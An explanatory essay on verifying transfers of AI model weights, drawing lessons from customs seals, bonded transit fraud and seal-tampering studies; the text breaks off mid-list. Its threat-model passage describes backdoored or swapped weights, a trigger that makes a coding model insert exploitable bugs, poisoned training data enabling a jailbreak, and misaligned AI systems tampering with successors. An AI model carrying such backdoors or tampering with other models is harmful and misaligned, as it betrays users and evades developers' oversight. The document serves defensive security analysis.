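# Sealed custody for AI model weights: what customs seals and bonded transit can teach about verifying transfers between labs, cloud providers and auditors

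## What moves when model weights are transferred, and what a seal is asked to prove

Sealed custody means keeping something closed while it is stored or moved, so that people can check whether it is intact by examining the seal and the records instead of the contents. Customs authorities depend on it when they let cargo cross their territory unopened. Companies that build large AI models now have a similar problem. Some of their most valuable assets are sets of very large files, many of which are stored on machines owned by others, such as cloud providers. When a developer transfers these files, the recipient wants to know that they are the ones the developer sent, and the developer wants to know that nobody along the way kept a copy.

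### What the files contain

The files hold a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. A model with one trillion weights, also called parameters, takes up 2 terabytes when each is stored in two bytes. Storing each weight in one byte instead, a form of quantisation, halves that. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, put frontier models, the most capable of their time, in the terabytes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) gives a range from under a gigabyte for small quantised models to more than a terabyte for the largest.

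RAND says the large size of the weights helps defenders, because it makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. Size helps less during an authorised transfer, when terabytes are supposed to leave the building. Two terabytes is also a small amount of data by data-centre standards. A 10-gigabit-per-second link can transfer it in about 27 minutes, and it fits on a portable drive.

A recipient can learn very little about a model by opening its files. Ordinary software consists of written instructions that people can read. A model picks up its behaviour from patterns in its training data, and no line in the file corresponds to "refuse this request" or "write secure code". When Google announced a tool for signing models, it described them as an "uninspectable collection of weights". The recipient can run the model and watch what it does, but this can miss a backdoor, a behaviour that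 appears only when the input includes a particular trigger. Researchers also look for backdoors by analysing the weights directly. In *AI Integrity*, a study of secret tampering with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) judge those methods and the other defences they survey to be significantly underdeveloped.

The first difference between weights and freight is that a customs officer who distrusts a seal can cut it and count the boxes, while the recipient of a model has no such fallback. The recipient therefore has to rely more on the seal and the records.

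The package also usually contains more than the weights. Google points out that model files sometimes come with arbitrary code, and that an attacker can exploit a model's file format so that loading the model runs the attacker's code. A seal that covered only the weights would not reveal malicious code added to the accompanying files.

### The journeys

The best-documented transfer is from a developer to a host, the organisation whose machines store and run the model. This arrangement can be complicated. Claude, the model family of the American developer Anthropic, is available through four platforms that Anthropic operates and two that its partners operate, according to *Model deprecations*, a page of Anthropic's technical documentation. Anthropic operates its own service and others on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft's Foundry. AWS runs Claude in a service called Amazon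 Bedrock, and Google runs a separate version on Google Cloud. The two partners set their own retirement dates, so a model that Anthropic has withdrawn from the platforms it operates may still be running on theirs.

Who operates the model matters for custody because it determines who can inspect the weights after delivery. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, Bedrock puts each developer's models into a dedicated deployment account that the developer cannot access. This protects customers' data, as AWS says, but it also means that a developer who wants to check its own weights after handover must rely on what AWS reports. Google Cloud customers have been able to choose between the Google-managed and the Anthropic-managed arrangement since October 2026, as Gerstenhaber (2026) announced in *Expanding Claude availability and deployment choice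 on Google Cloud*.

A buyer can't tell from a listing in Microsoft Foundry's catalogue alone whose machines hold a model's weights. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* describes two options under the Foundry name. In the first, the model runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud and Anthropic operates it. In the second, Anthropic hosts the model itself, an option it recommends for models that are not yet on Azure.

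Weights also travel between data centres. On 9 November 2026 Microsoft announced Claude Mythos 5.2 in Foundry. Three weeks later Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026) announced the same model in AWS GovCloud, a separate part of Amazon's cloud for American government work. Each new region that runs a model needs access to the weights, and every extra copy must be accounted for.

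The newest destination for model weights is the customer's own premises. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026), published on 2 December, announced that Claude can now run in customers' data centres, on equipment that AWS installs and operates. The Turkish bank Akbank and the Brazilian oil company Petrobras are among those looking to use it. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reported a day later that OpenAI's models are coming to the same service. Custody of Claude's weights is now split among three parties: Anthropic sets the security requirements, AWS runs the machines, and the customer supplies the floor space and power. The customer therefore controls access to the building, although it neither owns nor operates the weights.

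Weights may also be sent to an outside auditor. Much auditing needs no transfer, since the auditor can query the model over a network. To analyze the weights themselves, the auditor must either receive a copy or work on a machine that already holds them. A developer sending weights to a host worries about what the host will do with them, whereas an auditor has to worry that the sender could hand over a better-behaved model than the one it sells. Customs officers face a similar problem when a shipper's declaration does not match what is in the crate.

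On any of these routes, the files can travel over a network or by courier on drives. Drives can carry both physical and digital seals, but a network transfer has only a digital seal and may pass through equipment controlled by several parties. Spoczynski and Melara treat networks, distribution channels and storage systems as potentially compromised, along with the host's operating system and any outside firm that converts the model into another format. The risk from a converter is easy to overlook because it has a legitimate reason to change every file.

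### Alteration and theft

A transfer puts three properties at risk, and each can fail without the others. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the weights. Integrity means that the weights have not changed since a stated moment. Authenticity means that they come from the party named as their source. Authenticity is listed separately here, though Banerjee and Aarne include it in integrity, because a file can arrive unaltered and still come from an impostor.

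Theft breaks confidentiality but not the other two properties, because the thief copies the files while the originals stay in place and the model keeps working as before. Alteration can leave confidentiality intact, as when an employee authorized to read the weights replaces them with others.

Banerjee and Aarne put nation-states first among those who might secretly alter a model, because they have the motives and resources and have sabotaged other countries' critical technology before. They distinguish sabotage, in which a state degrades a rival's model, from subversion, in which it plants a behaviour that serves its own ends. A subverted coding model, for example, could insert exploitable bugs when it recognises an American government project. Insiders come next, including employees recruited by a foreign service and senior executives, who can often override security controls and might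 want a model loyal to themselves. The list continues with terrorist groups, whose skills are limited, and AI systems whose goals have diverged from their developer's and which might tamper with a successor. Ordinary criminals are a minor concern because stealing the weights or holding a company's data to ransom pays better and takes less skill.

Banerjee and Aarne expect these attackers to work mainly by poisoning training data, before there is anything to seal. They also single out one attack on finished weights, the "model swap", in which someone trains a compromised model elsewhere and puts it in place of the real one. They recommend guarding against swaps with checksums (fingerprints of the files) and signatures, checked at each stage.

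They worry less about direct edits to the weights, such as zeroing some of them or adding random noise, because both leave traces. The zeros are visible, and noise makes the model measurably worse than expected from the developer's saved records. This argument is persuasive for crude damage but weaker for careful edits, since *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) found that a working backdoor can require changes to remarkably few weights. The comparison also requires the developer's records, which a host or auditor receiving the weights may not have.

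Policy work has concentrated on theft. RAND's report deals "exclusively" with the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, and describes integrity as important but outside its scope. There were good reasons to focus on theft. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a model of that kind cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (word fragments), so a thief would avoid nearly all of the expense. Leading models had already leaked, irreversibly, in at least one case. The resulting framework covers 38 distinct ways of attacking and five levels of security, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the firm of one co-author. A later RAND report extends the framework to the research ideas behind the models, again with a focus on unauthorised access. In 2026, Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent for integrity.

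Some defences, such as limiting who can access the weights, protect against both theft and sabotage. But a host could satisfy a developer that nobody has stolen a model and still be unable to show a customer that the model is the right one.

### Four tools

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing one bit of a 2 TB file changes the hash, so two parties can check that they hold the same file by comparing hashes, without sending the file itself.

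A digital signature is a value that someone creates with a private key and that anyone can check with the matching public key. A signature on a file's hash shows who vouched for the file, but not whether that person was honest or had inspected the file.

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key can read it. This keeps model weights confidential in transit and in storage. However, the host ordinarily has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and from then on something else must protect them.

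In remote attestation, a processor produces a signed report identifying its hardware and the software it is running. This is most useful with a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor designed to keep code and data hidden from the machine's operator. A developer can use the report to decide whether to trust a machine it has not inspected in person.

### Five questions

A host that calls a model "verified" may mean any of several things, and evidence for one often doesn't support another. A transfer of weights raises five questions.

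1. *Was the right thing sealed?* The seal goes on after the packing. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 absorbed it in training, which, by Banerjee and Aarne's account, gave users a way past the model's safety limits. A perfect seal on that model would have preserved the flaw perfectly. Google attaches the same condition to its signing tool: the guarantee holds if the training infrastructure was trustworthy.

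2. *Was it changed on the way?* This is the question of integrity in its narrow sense, and the one that hashes and signatures fit best. It has a definite answer, provided the recipient obtained the correct fingerprint by a route the attacker did not control.

3. *Was it copied?* Here the comparison with freight breaks down. A thief who takes a crate leaves a gap in the container. A thief who copies a file leaves the file, and its hash still matches. Encryption and access controls make copying harder, but no inspection of the delivered weights can show that it did not happen.

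4. *Did it arrive?* Customs authorities keep a transit movement open until someone confirms arrival, and they pursue the carrier if nobody does. For weights, the confirmation would have to cover a complete set of files on the intended machine. It should also cover whatever the transfer left behind, such as the courier's drives or a copy in temporary storage.

5. *Is it what now runs?* A host may check a file and then load something else. Spoczynski and Melara describe a narrower version of the problem, in which an attacker alters the weights in the interval after one processor has checked them and before another begins to use them. There are innocent versions as well. Anthropic runs Claude on three makes of chip, each needing its own optimisations, and InfoQ (2025) reported that a latent bug in the compiler for one of them, the software that translates a model's operations into instructions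 for the chip, had affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. A bug of that kind leaves every weight file, and every hash, exactly as it was.

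## How bonded transit works and where it has failed

Bonded transit allows goods to cross a country under customs control with import duty suspended and payment guaranteed if the goods do not arrive. For example, a lorry might carry washing machines from Türkiye through Georgia to Azerbaijan. Georgian customs officers could charge import duty at one border and refund it at the other, or unload the lorry and count the boxes at both, but either would be slow. Under bonded transit, they let the lorry through unopened and accept some risk that the driver will sell the washing machines in Tbilisi without paying duty.

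Three of the five questions about weights also apply to physical goods in customs transit: whether somebody sealed the right thing, whether it changed on the way, and whether it arrived. Auditors and parliamentary investigators have examined customs transit for decades and have found problems mostly in the paperwork and rarely in the seals.

### One load under the TIR Convention

The washing machines could travel under the TIR Convention, a 1975 treaty named after the French term for international road transport. The United Nations' *TIR Convention* status page lists 79 parties, including the European Union. Brazil is the newest, and the treaty took effect there on 30 July 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *TIR Convention* entry.

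The process starts before there is anything to carry. A seal on a door is worthless if a thief can take off a side panel, so an inspector must first approve the vehicle or container. The load compartment has to meet four conditions:

- Nobody can remove or add goods without breaking the seal or leaving obvious traces.
- Officers can fit a seal simply and effectively.
- There are no concealed spaces in which someone could hide goods.
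- Officers can easily get at every space that could hold goods.

The construction rules specify in detail how to make tampering leave traces. An early version banned blind rivets because someone can remove and replace them from one side without leaving a mark. A canvas cover sewn from several pieces needed two seams at each join. One seam had to be visible only from the inside and sewn in thread of a different colour, which makes it hard to unpick the cover at the roadside and sew it up again. Approval lapsed after two years unless an inspector renewed it.

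The haulier then obtains a TIR carnet, which serves as both the customs declaration and proof that a guarantee exists, according to *Principles of the TIR regime* from Spain's tax agency, the Agencia Tributaria. Each carnet covers a single journey. Hauliers also send the details electronically in advance to the customs offices on the route, according to *How TIR works*, a guide from the International Road Transport Union (IRU), which distributes the carnets. Every later officer can compare the load with the declaration.

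At the office of departure, Turkish officers must satisfy themselves that the list of goods is accurate. They then fit a seal, or check one already fitted by an authorised person. Some shippers may inspect the goods themselves. On an ordinary journey, nobody compares the goods with the list again until the lorry reaches its destination, so a mistake or lie at departure can go undetected until then, even if the seal is intact.

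At the Georgian border the driver presents the vehicle, its load and the carnet. Officers check that the seal is intact and that the data match, then send the lorry on. Georgia accepts the Turkish seal and gives it the same legal protection as its own, though its officers may add a second seal, set a time limit and prescribe a route.

Article 5, as printed in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *TIR Convention* (1983), generally exempts sealed goods from examination en route. To prevent abuse, customs officers may still open and examine a load in exceptional cases, particularly when they suspect an irregularity. They must then record the checks and the new seals in the carnet, which lets the next officer tell an inspection from a break-in. Without this power, officers could not examine goods smuggled past the office of departure until they reached their destination.

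In Azerbaijan, officers check the seal, remove it, inspect the goods and send an electronic confirmation. That ends the journey, but it doesn't complete the customs procedure. The European Union (2022) text of the convention separately defines discharge as the customs authorities' recognition that the operation ended correctly. They establish this by comparing data from the office where the load left the country or reached its destination with data from the office where it started or entered. Georgia does this for its own stretch of road. The comparison links the lorry at the Azerbaijani border to the load that entered from Türkiye, which the lorry's arrival alone doesn't do.

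If officials in Azerbaijan find the seal broken, it may be impossible to tell where that happened. When nobody can establish the country where an irregularity took place, the treaty treats it as having happened where officials detected it.

### What the guarantee covers

Suppose the washing machines disappear in Georgia. An association that Georgian customs have approved as a guarantor is jointly liable for the duties and taxes with whoever originally owed them. According to the IRU, customs should first seek the money from the people directly responsible. If that fails, for example because the haulier is bankrupt, the association pays and reclaims the cost through an international chain of guarantees.

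Each country sets its own guarantee limit, between $50,000 and €100,000 per carnet. The European Union has applied the recommended maximum of €100,000 since June 2017, when it raised its limit from €60,000, according to IRU's *Rise in EU guarantee limits for TIR* (2017). The guarantee lets customs admit an unfamiliar haulier's lorry without asking for a cash deposit at each border.

The payment compensates for lost tax. It does not recover the goods, and it is not evidence of where they went or what was in the compartment. The guarantor is also liable for goods that were in the sealed compartment but not on the list. However, when officials calculate the sum due, they assume the list is correct unless they have evidence otherwise. A haulier who declares cheap goods but carries expensive ones therefore reduces the likely bill if the load disappears.

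Discharge also matters to the guarantor. Under the 1983 text, once a country had discharged a carnet without conditions, it could no longer claim payment from the guaranteeing association unless the discharge had been obtained improperly or by fraud. Customs had one year to notify the association that a carnet had not been discharged, or two years in a case of fraud. People could therefore profit from obtaining an arrival stamp for goods that had never arrived.

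### An American shipment, with dates

The United States has a domestic version called the in-bond system. Its basic arrangement dates from the 1800s, according to *International Trade* (2007), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The bond is a contract between three parties: the carrier or other business that makes the promise, a surety (normally an insurance company) that backs it, and US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which collects if the promise is broken.

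Suppose a container of clothing lands in Los Angeles, bound for Mexico through Laredo, Texas. If CBP approves the movement and the container leaves on 1 March, it must reach Laredo within 30 days, by 31 March, under the deadlines in the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Revenue Collection* (2026). A barge would have 60 days. If the container arrives on 20 March, the carrier has 15 days to export it, until 4 April. If the owner wanted to sell the clothing in the United States instead, the import papers would have to be filed within the same 15 days, and duty would then be payable.

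A movement is overdue once either deadline passes. The importer or carrier may then face fines, penalties or liquidated damages (sums fixed in advance by contract), and the carrier may also owe the duties, taxes and fees. A CBP official told the auditors that when nobody has confirmed a shipment's arrival, the agency may presume that the goods entered the American market illegally until the carrier proves otherwise.

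That presumption lets CBP start a claim from the missing entry alone, without finding the clothing or catching anyone selling it. It works because goods can be in only one place, so a container in a Los Angeles warehouse cannot also be honestly reported at the border in Laredo. If a thief copied model weights, it would not reveal the theft, because the originals would still arrive.

### When cheating pays

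The carrier has a choice between exporting the clothing and selling it. Let *G* be the gain from selling it, *p* the chance that customs find out, and *F* everything the carrier then loses, including the unpaid duty. The expected profit from cheating is

*G* − *pF*.

Cheating does not pay when the penalty, *F*, is greater than the gain, *G*, divided by the chance of being caught, *p*. If the gain is $10,000 and customs catch one cheat in ten, the penalty has to be more than $100,000.

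The penalty in this formula is the amount that customs collect. They collect nothing from a $1 million fine on a company that has already dissolved, so they have to detect cheating while someone can still pay. The formula also assumes that the cheat cares only about average profit. Someone who dreads prison may comply even when detection is much less likely than the formula requires, while someone with nothing to lose may cheat however likely detection is.

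A guarantee equal to the full duty protects the treasury, provided that customs notice the loss and make a claim, but it is too small to deter smuggling. If the smuggler's gain is the unpaid duty and the only penalty is paying that duty, then the expected penalty, *pF*, is smaller than the gain, *G*, whenever there is any chance of escape. When the surety pays and cannot recover the money from the smuggler, the smuggler loses even less.

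Guarantees can still deter indirectly, since a surety has reason to turn away customers it expects to cause losses. Under TIR, hauliers must also meet minimum conditions and obtain official authorisation before using carnets.

### Cigarettes and rubber stamps

Europe tested this condition at great expense in the 1990s. The European Union's own arrangement, Community transit, used the same elements as TIR: suspended duty, a declaration, a guarantee and proof of arrival. It began with six countries and by 1996 covered the 15 member states and eight neighbours. The newspaper European Voice (1996) reported that it handled 18 million documents a year, with 450 billion ecu of tax at stake (the euro later replaced the ecu one for one). That is an average of 25,000 ecu per document. The duty on one lorry-load of cigarettes was 1.5 million ecu, sixty times the average.

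Customs relied on a stamped paper document as proof of arrival. Bart Staes, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, described the procedure in a debate recorded in the European Parliament's *Combating cigarette smuggling (EC-Philip Morris agreement)* (2007). Customs stamped the document where the lorry entered the Union. When the lorry reached the other side, a second office stamped the same document and sent it back to the first office, which could then close the movement.

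Smugglers sold the cigarettes inside the Union and supplied the second stamp themselves. John Tomlinson, the British member who chaired the Parliament's inquiry into the frauds, told European Voice that it was astonishingly easy to obtain forged, stolen or misused genuine stamps. Detection then depended on one person in an office spotting the difference. European Voice (1997) reported that ten people at the German sorting office in Hamm dealt with almost 20,000 forms a day, which is about 14 seconds per form if all ten did nothing else for eight hours.

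Even for legitimate shipments, the form could take up to 300 days to come back, although people in the trade thought two weeks was feasible. A missing form was therefore very weak evidence of fraud, and by the time the first office became suspicious, the lorry, the cigarettes and quite possibly the company were gone.

Dutch customs scanned 130,000 of the four million containers that arrived in the country's ports each year, or 3.25 per cent. If a random scan at that rate had been the smuggler's only risk, the penalty would have had to exceed 46 million ecu per lorry to outweigh a gain of 1.5 million. This is a rough illustration, since customs officers do not choose containers at random and have other ways of catching smugglers. A scan at the port also cannot detect the removal of cigarettes from the lorry later.

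The smuggler's gain is also uncertain. The Independent's account of the inquiry's findings put the tax on a container of cigarettes lower, at about 1 million ecu, almost all of it potential profit for the smuggler. At that figure, the necessary penalty would still have been about 31 million. Today's TIR ceiling of €100,000 would cover only a fifteenth of the duty on the 1.5-million load. The ceiling limits only what the guarantor owes. The smuggler remains liable for the rest, but a treasury that cannot find the smuggler is unlikely to collect it.

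So the condition failed badly, and smugglers took advantage. Estimates of the losses vary. In 1996 European Voice put the cost to taxpayers at up to 2 billion ecu a year, while the inquiry's interim report put the total since 1990 at several billion. The head of Dutch customs estimated that tobacco fraud in the Netherlands alone had cost more than 530 million ecu in one year, mostly in unpaid excise duty and value added tax.

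This was a failure of the record. The office that sealed the lorry never saw it again and closed the movement on the basis of a stamped form. A smuggler who could get the form falsely stamped therefore had no need to defeat the seal, and a better seal would not have prevented the fraud.

### Replacing the stamps

The European Parliament's inquiry, the first of its kind under the Union's founding treaty, ended in early 1997 with some forty recommendations, several of which would have raised the chance of detection. According to the summary in the European Parliament's *Allegations of infringements or poor administration under Community transit procedures* (1997), the committee wanted maximum journey times, restrictions on routes, tracking devices on vehicles, and a duty to give notice before changing the destination. It also wanted a computer system to replace paper documents as soon as possible.

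The committee also wanted guarantees for other means of transport, including shipping, and a fairer spread of liability among everyone who had a financial interest in the goods or physical charge of them. Member states kept 10 per cent of the customs duties they collected for the Union, and the committee wanted them to earn that share by showing that they were protecting the Union's money.

The New Computerised Transit System was working in all member states by January 2006, later than planned. It stopped people from using forged stamps or falsified papers to close transit movements, according to the European Parliament's *Report on the implications of the agreement between the Community, Member States* (2007). It was also meant to show in real time when goods had left customs supervision, so that officials could start inquiries at once.

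The European Court of Auditors visited 11 member states, which together handled 80 per cent of transit movements, and found that none of them met the deadlines for starting enquiries. The new computer system could flag a missing lorry, but someone still had to look for it. Nor could the system prevent false declarations, because a trader could declare a lorry full of cigarettes as furniture electronically just as easily as on paper.

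It is hard to say whether the system paid for itself. An outside study put its cost at €359 million, against a forecast benefit of €5 billion to €10 billion over five years. The auditors could find no reliable figures for transit fraud across the Union, either before or after the system was introduced, and the European Parliament declined to call the balance positive until the European Commission produced some. In the 2007 debate, Staes still called the episode a success story. Jean-Pierre Audy, a French member, answered that a computer system was necessary but never sufficient, and that the weakness was in how the member states applied the rules.

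The most interesting repair was made outside the transit system. The inquiry had found that some tobacco companies were colluding with the smugglers, and the Commission and several member states sued Philip Morris in New York. In a 2004 settlement, the company agreed to pay $1.25 billion over 12 years. It also agreed to help trace its cigarettes and to pay the evaded duty when customs seized loads that broke the agreement's terms, up to €1.5 million per container. This put part of the penalty on a company that could afford it, could not disappear, and had some control over who bought its cigarettes in bulk.

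### Counting what never arrived

American auditors have spent three decades on a more basic difficulty. CBP has struggled to say how many in-bond shipments are missing.

For its 2007 report, GAO visited ten ports and asked what share of their in-bond records from fiscal year 2005 were still open, meaning that nobody had recorded the end of the movement. Six ports could answer, and at one of them 77 per cent of the records were open. Los Angeles, thought to be the busiest port, had no reliable figure.

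An in-bond record can stay open even if the cargo was not smuggled. If a carrier started a second in-bond movement for the same cargo, closing the second left the first open. Carriers could usually change the destination port without telling CBP, and clerks on both sides forgot steps. CBP officials blamed such errors for most of the open records, and they may well have been right. But if most open records are mistakes, a real diversion looks the same in the records as a clerical error.

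Between September 1999 and December 2002, smugglers declared more than 7,500 shipments of clothing in Los Angeles for export to Mexico through Laredo, the route in the example above, but delivered them to customers across the United States. The government lost an estimated $100 million or more. The average loss per shipment was modest, roughly $13,000, but the smugglers averaged almost 190 shipments a month.

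Record-keeping failed here too. Customs had paperwork for a planned export but no dependable way to notice that the export had not taken place. Moving the paperwork onto a computer did not fix this by itself. GAO found that carriers and brokers could open, process and close electronic records of a movement without any involvement from CBP, which means a carrier could record a false export without forging a stamp.

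Nearly two decades later, the Treasury Office of Inspector General returned to the question. By then CBP had a newer computer system with two standard reports on overdue shipments. One listed shipments that had not reached their destination port in time, and the other listed those that had arrived but had not left the country in time. In September 2022 the auditors asked how the reports identified overdue shipments. When staff checked, they found that the underlying query was wrong. Among other faults, it used an irrelevant date. The people who wrote the code had left, and nobody had documented it.

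CBP corrected the query, and in April 2023 supplied the auditors with both versions of the reports for fiscal year 2020:

| Overdue movements listed for fiscal 2020 | Original query | Corrected query |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reach the destination port in time | 516,080 | 0 |
| Arrived, but did not leave the country in time | 717,474 | 736,848 |
| Total | 1,233,554 | 736,848 |

Nearly half a million overdue shipments thus disappeared from the records, although no containers had moved. The figure of zero overdue shipments is hard to believe, because it would mean that every in-bond shipment in the country reached its port on time for a whole year, even though that was the first year of the pandemic. CBP staff could not explain the figure.

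The auditors tried to check the reports against a separate extract of the year's data, which held 53.63 million records. Forty-nine per cent of the movements on the corrected reports did not appear in the extract. Staff suggested that an unknown filter might have removed them. The auditors could not establish how many shipments were overdue, or how much revenue had been lost on them.

CBP had also built a programme to measure compliance, but it sampled only shipments that had reached their destination, so it could not measure how many never arrived. The agency's published estimate of revenue lost to trade violations in fiscal 2020, $90.55 million, also left out overdue in-bond shipments. CBP accepted all four of the audit's recommendations and expects to finish the work on its reports by 29 January 2027.

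A developer that asks a host to list every copy of its weights, or every transfer that never finished, depends on the same kind of query. An empty result is weak evidence unless someone has tested the query on a case with a known answer. A simple test would be to leave a transfer unfinished on purpose and check whether it appears on the list.

### Trusted shippers and dishonest loads

In the cigarette and clothing frauds, goods left the transit system when they should have stayed in it. In other cases, somebody loaded the wrong goods or misdescribed the load at the start.

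In 2006 CBP seized 77 containers of counterfeit trainers and designer clothes, worth nearly $70 million, that had entered at Los Angeles with papers for export to Mexico. In-bond shipments accounted for about 30 per cent of the value of all goods seized that year for infringing trademarks and similar rights. Seals don't help against this kind of fraud, because the goods are already counterfeit when the container is sealed.

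Vague declarations make such loads harder to find. In-bond forms required only a general description and an estimated value, while the full import papers required precise tariff codes. According to figures GAO obtained from four large ports, a shipment's security score, which helps officers decide what to inspect, rose in 23 per cent of cases and fell in 47 per cent once the fuller papers came in. The first description had therefore given officers the wrong idea of the risk in more than two-thirds of cases, and in-bond cargo crossed the country on the basis of that description.

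Customs agencies cannot open everything, so they try to work out whom to trust. The main American scheme is the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT), in which companies accept extra security requirements in return for fewer inspections. In the deterrence condition, this means customs deliberately lowers *p* for members. That is reasonable if vetting keeps most cheats out and a member caught cheating loses something valuable, such as its membership.

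GAO's *Supply Chain Security*, published in January 2026, reports that 480 program participants were involved in about 2,200 security incidents, such as drug smuggling, in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Just under half of the incidents involved drugs. The 480 participants were only about 4 per cent of the program's members, and their incidents were about 1 per cent of all those in the cargo supply chain. These figures are approximate because CBP's data were incomplete and left out some incidents that companies had self-reported.

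The totals also do not separate drugs packed before the container was sealed from drugs added afterwards. If the drugs were packed before sealing, the failure happened at loading, and every later check of the seal would come out clean. If they were added in transit, either the seal failed or nobody checked it properly.

CBP did not penalize members as reliably as the scheme needed. GAO found that CBP investigated incidents inconsistently and sometimes recorded a decision to take no action without giving a reason. CBP took no action against one member after an incident in 2021, and that company was then involved in dozens more before CBP suspended it two years later. By May 2026 CBP had adopted written criteria for suspending and removing members, with a table that matches types of incident to penalties.

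## Physical seals and how reliably they show tampering

A customs officer who lets a sealed lorry through infers from the intact seal that nobody has opened the load. This inference fails if someone can open the seal, reach the cargo and close the seal again without leaving marks an inspector would notice. American government researchers spent years trying to do this to commercial and official seals, and succeeded with every design they studied in detail.

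### Seals, locks and alarms

A lock delays or discourages entry, a seal leaves evidence of entry for someone to find later, and a burglar alarm reports a break-in immediately. This terminology comes from *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection* by Johnston and Warner, who assessed security devices at Los Alamos and later at Argonne, two American national laboratories. Seals make sense where a strong lock would be impractical, as on a bottle of aspirin.

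Every seal needs a unique identifier, usually a serial number. Without one, an intruder could cut the seal off and fit another of the same type. Somebody also has to inspect the seal, because it gives no information until then.

Defeating a seal means opening it and then resealing the container without detection, using either the original seal or a counterfeit. Cutting off a seal and driving away does not count as defeating it, because the next inspector will see that the seal is missing.

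UNECE's *Strengthening technical regulations for container seals* (2004), a US government proposal to a United Nations working party, describes what an inspection should involve. Whoever receives a container looks for signs of tampering, compares the seal's number with the one on the cargo documents, and records the result and who did the check. If something is wrong, the receiver tells the shipper and the party handing over the container, then either refuses the container or accepts it and adds another seal.

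### What ISO 17712 tests

ISO 17712 is the international standard for mechanical seals on freight containers. ISO confirmed the current edition, *Freight containers* (2013), in December 2023. It has three classes of seal: indicative (I), security (S) and high-security (H). To classify a seal, a laboratory pulls, cuts, bends and strikes 25 samples, and the worst single result determines the class.

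| Test | Minimum for class S | Minimum for class H |
|---|---|---|
| Pulling the lock apart | 2.27 kN | 10 kN |
| Cutting | 2.224 kN | 3.336 kN |
| Bending a rigid seal | 22 Nm | 50 Nm |
| Bending a flexible seal | 251 cycles | 501 cycles |
| Impact, at 18 °C and at −27 °C | 27.12 J | 40.68 J |

Ten kilonewtons is about the weight of one tonne. Indicative seals fall below the S thresholds, and a person can break one by hand.

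These tests measure how hard a seal is to force open, which is the property one would want in a lock. ISO says the class names do not imply any difference in security against tampering.

Under a separate clause on tampering, an H seal must have features that reveal an attempt to open and refit it, and an inspector must be able to see the signs without a magnifying glass. However, the manufacturer tests these features itself, and an accredited auditor reviews the results. ISO did not base the classes on how long a seal resists tampering, because it found that laboratory measurements of this had little practical value for a standard. It reasons that someone with enough time and money can tamper with any security product.

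The standard leaves it to users to select, store and fit the seals and to keep records. According to the standard, even a well-chosen seal gives no security if it is fitted wrongly. Seals are especially vulnerable before they are closed, when a dishonest worker at the point of origin can alter them.

A seal's reliability also depends on the container. ISO requires bolt seals to be at least 18 mm wide because shipping staff had found that 17 mm ones could come off whole through worn door fittings. The traditional practice of putting the seal on the door handle was criticized in the American proposal of 2004 because the seal could be secretly tampered with there.

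### The study of 244 seals

The Los Alamos team measured how long seals resist tampering, and *Anti-Evidence Seals* (Johnston and Warner, 2006) includes the results for 244 designs. These ranged from simple mechanical seals to electronic ones, and their prices varied by a factor of 10,000. More than half were in use for critical applications, and 19 per cent had a role in nuclear safeguards.

The team counted a seal as defeated when an attack reliably fooled the inspection procedure the seal's users followed. If the team knew of no users, it tested against the manufacturer's recommended procedure or, failing that, one it considered typical. A single well-practised person carried out each attack with simple tools that almost anyone could obtain.

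| Fastest attack on each of the 244 seals | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry it out | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of attacking another seal of the same design | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to devise it | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

Expensive seals were barely better than cheap ones. The correlation between price and attack time was 0.10, so price accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in attack times. Each extra dollar spent on a seal delayed the attacker by an average of 0.3 seconds. An earlier study of 94 seals (Johnston and Garcia 1996, *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*) found a correlation of 0.08.

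The timings are for the quickest known attack by someone who had already practised it. Learning to do an attack well often took much longer than thinking of it. Individual attack times also varied widely around the averages, from three seconds to just over two hours in the 1996 study.

The evidence that inspectors would miss the attacks is weaker than the timings suggest. The team developed 393 attacks on the 244 seals. It confirmed 7 per cent of them in blind or double-blind tests with the seals' users or inspectors, and another 7 per cent in less formal tests, so people had examined attacked seals and missed the tampering for only about one attack in seven. For 52 per cent, the users agreed after a demonstration or briefing that the attack would work. The team judged the remaining 34 per cent from its own experience.

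A separate test supports the team's view of inspectors. At a security seals symposium in California in 2006, 71 specialists in tamper detection examined consumer packaging that a student on the team had tampered with, using only simple methods. Their results were statistically the same as guessing. This doesn't prove that the specialists had no skill, and consumer packaging is different from a steel bolt on a container. But if specialists can do this badly when they know they are being tested, a tired inspector at a loading dock may not do much better.

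### Voting machines in New Jersey

How well a seal works also depends on the seal use protocol, meaning the rules for making, storing, numbering, fitting, inspecting and destroying seals, and for training the people who do this. Andrew Appel, a computer scientist at Princeton, studied a particularly bad protocol as an expert witness in a lawsuit over New Jersey's electronic voting machines. Anyone who could open a machine unnoticed could replace its vote-counting software.

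Appel reports in Princeton CITP's *Seals on NJ voting machines, 2004-2008* that poll workers were supposed to write down the seals' serial numbers but forgot about half the time. In 2008 the seal on the circuit board cover was missing. Someone, probably a technician changing the batteries, had removed it, and nobody had replaced it. A seal on the vote cartridge appeared to hold the cover shut, but the cover came off without disturbing it. Counties also tended to reuse serial numbers, so an attacker could obtain a fresh seal with the right number.

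Appel told the court that seals could protect the machines only if five conditions held:

- The seals were in place whenever an attacker might want access.
- Nobody could remove the vote cartridge without leaving evidence on the seal.
- Nobody could take off the circuit-board cover without removing the seal.
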